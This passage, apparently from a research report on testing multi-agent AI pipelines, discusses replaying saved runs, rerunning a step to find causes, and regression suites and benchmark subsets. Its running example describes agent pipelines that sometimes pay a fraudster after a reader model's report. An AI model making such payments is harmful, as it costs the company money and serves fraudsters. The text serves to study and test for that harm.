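Saved model responses go out of date sooner than saved lookups. The planner's saved decision was a response to A's report, so it doesn't show what the planner would do after reading B's. How much a company can reuse therefore depends on which model it replaces. In a pipeline that runs strictly from reader to planner to executor, a test of a new executor can reuse the saved responses of both other models, a test of a new planner can reuse the reader's saved reports, and a test of a new reader can't reuse any model responses.

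Old recordings also contain only the situations the old models got into. If reader A usually left bank details out of its reports, its saved reports would make almost any planner look safe.

### Rerunning from an altered step

Replay can also help find the cause of a failure. Often, a person or a model looks for the cause by reading the record of a failed run and naming the step that went wrong. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) objects that a reader of finished records can't tell a cause from something that merely tends to accompany failure. By a widely used definition, the decisive step is the earliest one whose correction would have changed the outcome. Some methods adopt this definition but have a model estimate the step from the record, without making the correction and rerunning the agent.

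Three methods from 2026 do run it again:

- *CausalFlow* (2026) replaces a suspect step, re-executes what follows and checks whether failure turns into success.
- *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) draws one step afresh from the same model and measures how far the distribution of outcomes shifts.
- *ReplayRCA* (2026) restores a failed run to the state before a step, carries out a different action and lets the same agent continue several times. As a placebo, it also does this with the agent's original action.

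The tester needs the placebo because the selected runs all failed, and some failed by chance. On one of the 18 inboxes where only the pipeline with reader B paid the fraudster, the company restores the run to the moment before the planner reads the report, inserts A's report and continues ten times. The planner pays once. In the placebo, which uses B's own report, it pays seven times, so the report accounts for much of the harm on this inbox. If it had paid only twice with B's report, the original payment would have been mostly chance.

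There is little evidence yet on how accurately these methods find causes. *ReplayRCA* notes that reported accuracy in identifying the faulty step remains low on Who&When, a benchmark of failures in multi-agent systems. *Causal Agent Replay* was tested on synthetic cases with a known cause, a weaker test than failures from real pipelines. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* says that methods that rerun agents lack a measured certificate for the replay, which apparently means evidence that the replay is faithful to the original run.

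*ReplayRCA* also credits any intervention that works, even if it leaves the original mistake in place. This makes it more useful for finding a repair than for deciding which model to blame.

### Checks that need no new runs

Some tests need only the saved runs. In *AgentAssay*, Bhardwaj sorts the checks as follows:

| Check | New runs needed? | What saved runs can show |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | No | Which tools and paths the agent has used so far |
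| Rules on behaviour ("contracts") | No | Actual violations |
| Metamorphic relations | No, if both runs of each pair are on record | How often the relation fails |
| Mutation testing | Partly | Whether the evaluator notices altered results |
| Comparison with a new version | Yes, for the new version | The old version's results |

The second row is probably the most useful for safety. If the company learns of a new type of fraud, it can write a rule for it and search last month's payments at almost no cost. Every violation the search finds is real, assuming the rule is right. If the search finds none, the company learns little about frauds that nobody attempted that month.

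The third row allows less reuse than it appears to. A log of ordinary work contains the original inbox but rarely the same inbox with one email added, so someone usually has to make the second run. Bhardwaj's guarantee for saved runs also assumes that the runs are independent samples of the work the agent will face.

Bhardwaj points out that when a model is replaced, stored results from the old version can serve as the baseline, which halves the number of live runs. However, this loses the protection that interleaving gives against changes at the provider or in the judge. A company could rerun the old version on a sample of the inboxes to check that the stored results still hold.

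### Test suites in deployed systems

Companies that frequently change their agents need a routine test that doesn't require anyone to design a new experiment. Zhou (2026), in *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software*, proposes a frozen set of important cases and past failures. The company reruns it whenever the model version, the prompts or the document retrieval method changes, and after major updates to the documents. The comparison tests safety directly by looking for weaker refusals, new leaks of sensitive data and new factual errors, and it ignores differences in wording. Testers add new attacks to the set as they discover them. Zhou illustrates the proposal with an assistant for a clinical research platform but doesn't measure how many harmful changes such a set would catch. Few developers seem to test for such outcomes. Huo and colleagues cite a study of open-source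 agent projects in which only 7% to 8% of tests concerned security, performance, privacy and similar requirements.

Rerunning a full benchmark is slow, so other researchers have looked for smaller sets of questions. *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (She and Lin, 2026) studies a data-analysis agent with tens of thousands of monthly users, whose 519-question benchmark takes about three hours to run. The paper uses 287 earlier runs to choose questions and 287 later runs to test how well a subset predicts the full score.

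The deployed method estimates each question's difficulty from past results, sorts the questions by difficulty, divides the list into equal groups and takes the middle question of each. With 200 questions, its estimate of the full pass rate was off by 1.40 percentage points on average, compared with 1.79 for randomly chosen questions. A method that picked each question based on the answers so far had a lower average error of 1.03 points, but was more complicated to operate. The deployed method's fixed subsets were also more accurate than random choice on 299 runs of five other families of agents, with an average error of 1.47 points at 200 questions.

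The study measured only whether the agent answered correctly, and She and Lin say they did not test how often a subset would miss a regression or change a release decision. An error of 1.4 points may be acceptable for a pass rate, but it is large beside the purchasing company's two-point margin. Sorting by difficulty also helps little when most inboxes have never led to harm, because past results can't rank them. The researchers also recommend choosing the questions again after a material change to the agent's models, and a replacement test involves such a change.

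They also tried reusing old verdicts for questions that almost always passed or almost always failed. This was less accurate than the other methods for the same number of executed questions. It would also be a poor choice for safety, because the company would skip inboxes on which reader A has never paid the fraudster, and reader B could do new harm there.

*CASPER* (Muse, Briand and colleagues, 2026) selects tests based on how the agent has changed. It groups tasks on which the old agent behaved similarly and either mostly succeeded or mostly failed. It then runs one to four tasks from each group with the new version, compares the outcomes and recorded behaviour with the old agent's, and ranks the groups by how likely the new version is to do worse on them. The company would run tasks from the top-ranked groups first.

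They tested this on SWE-bench Verified with one coding agent, using two prompt changes and two model changes. Replacing Claude Sonnet 4.5 with Claude Opus 4.5 raised the share of solved issues from 71.4% to 76.8%, but the new version failed more often in 7 of the 52 groups. Replacing Devstral Small 2 with Kimi K2 Thinking raised the share from 56.4% to 63.4%, but 13 of the 52 groups got worse. The method's ranking put the groups that got worse nearer the top than a random order did.

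Some of those groups may have got worse only by chance. Muse and colleagues count any rise in failures as a regression, and they formed the groups from the old version's results. If the old agent solved every issue in a group, a single unlucky failure by the new one counts as a regression. Rerunning the old agent unchanged would show how many groups "regress" by chance alone.

The outcome measured here was again task success. One of the behavioural signals depends on a known correct repair, so a safety version would need its own signals, such as whether the planner looked up an account before paying. Until someone tests such a version on harmful outcomes, the company would do better to use small subsets for minor prompt edits and run its full set of inboxes whenever it replaces a model.
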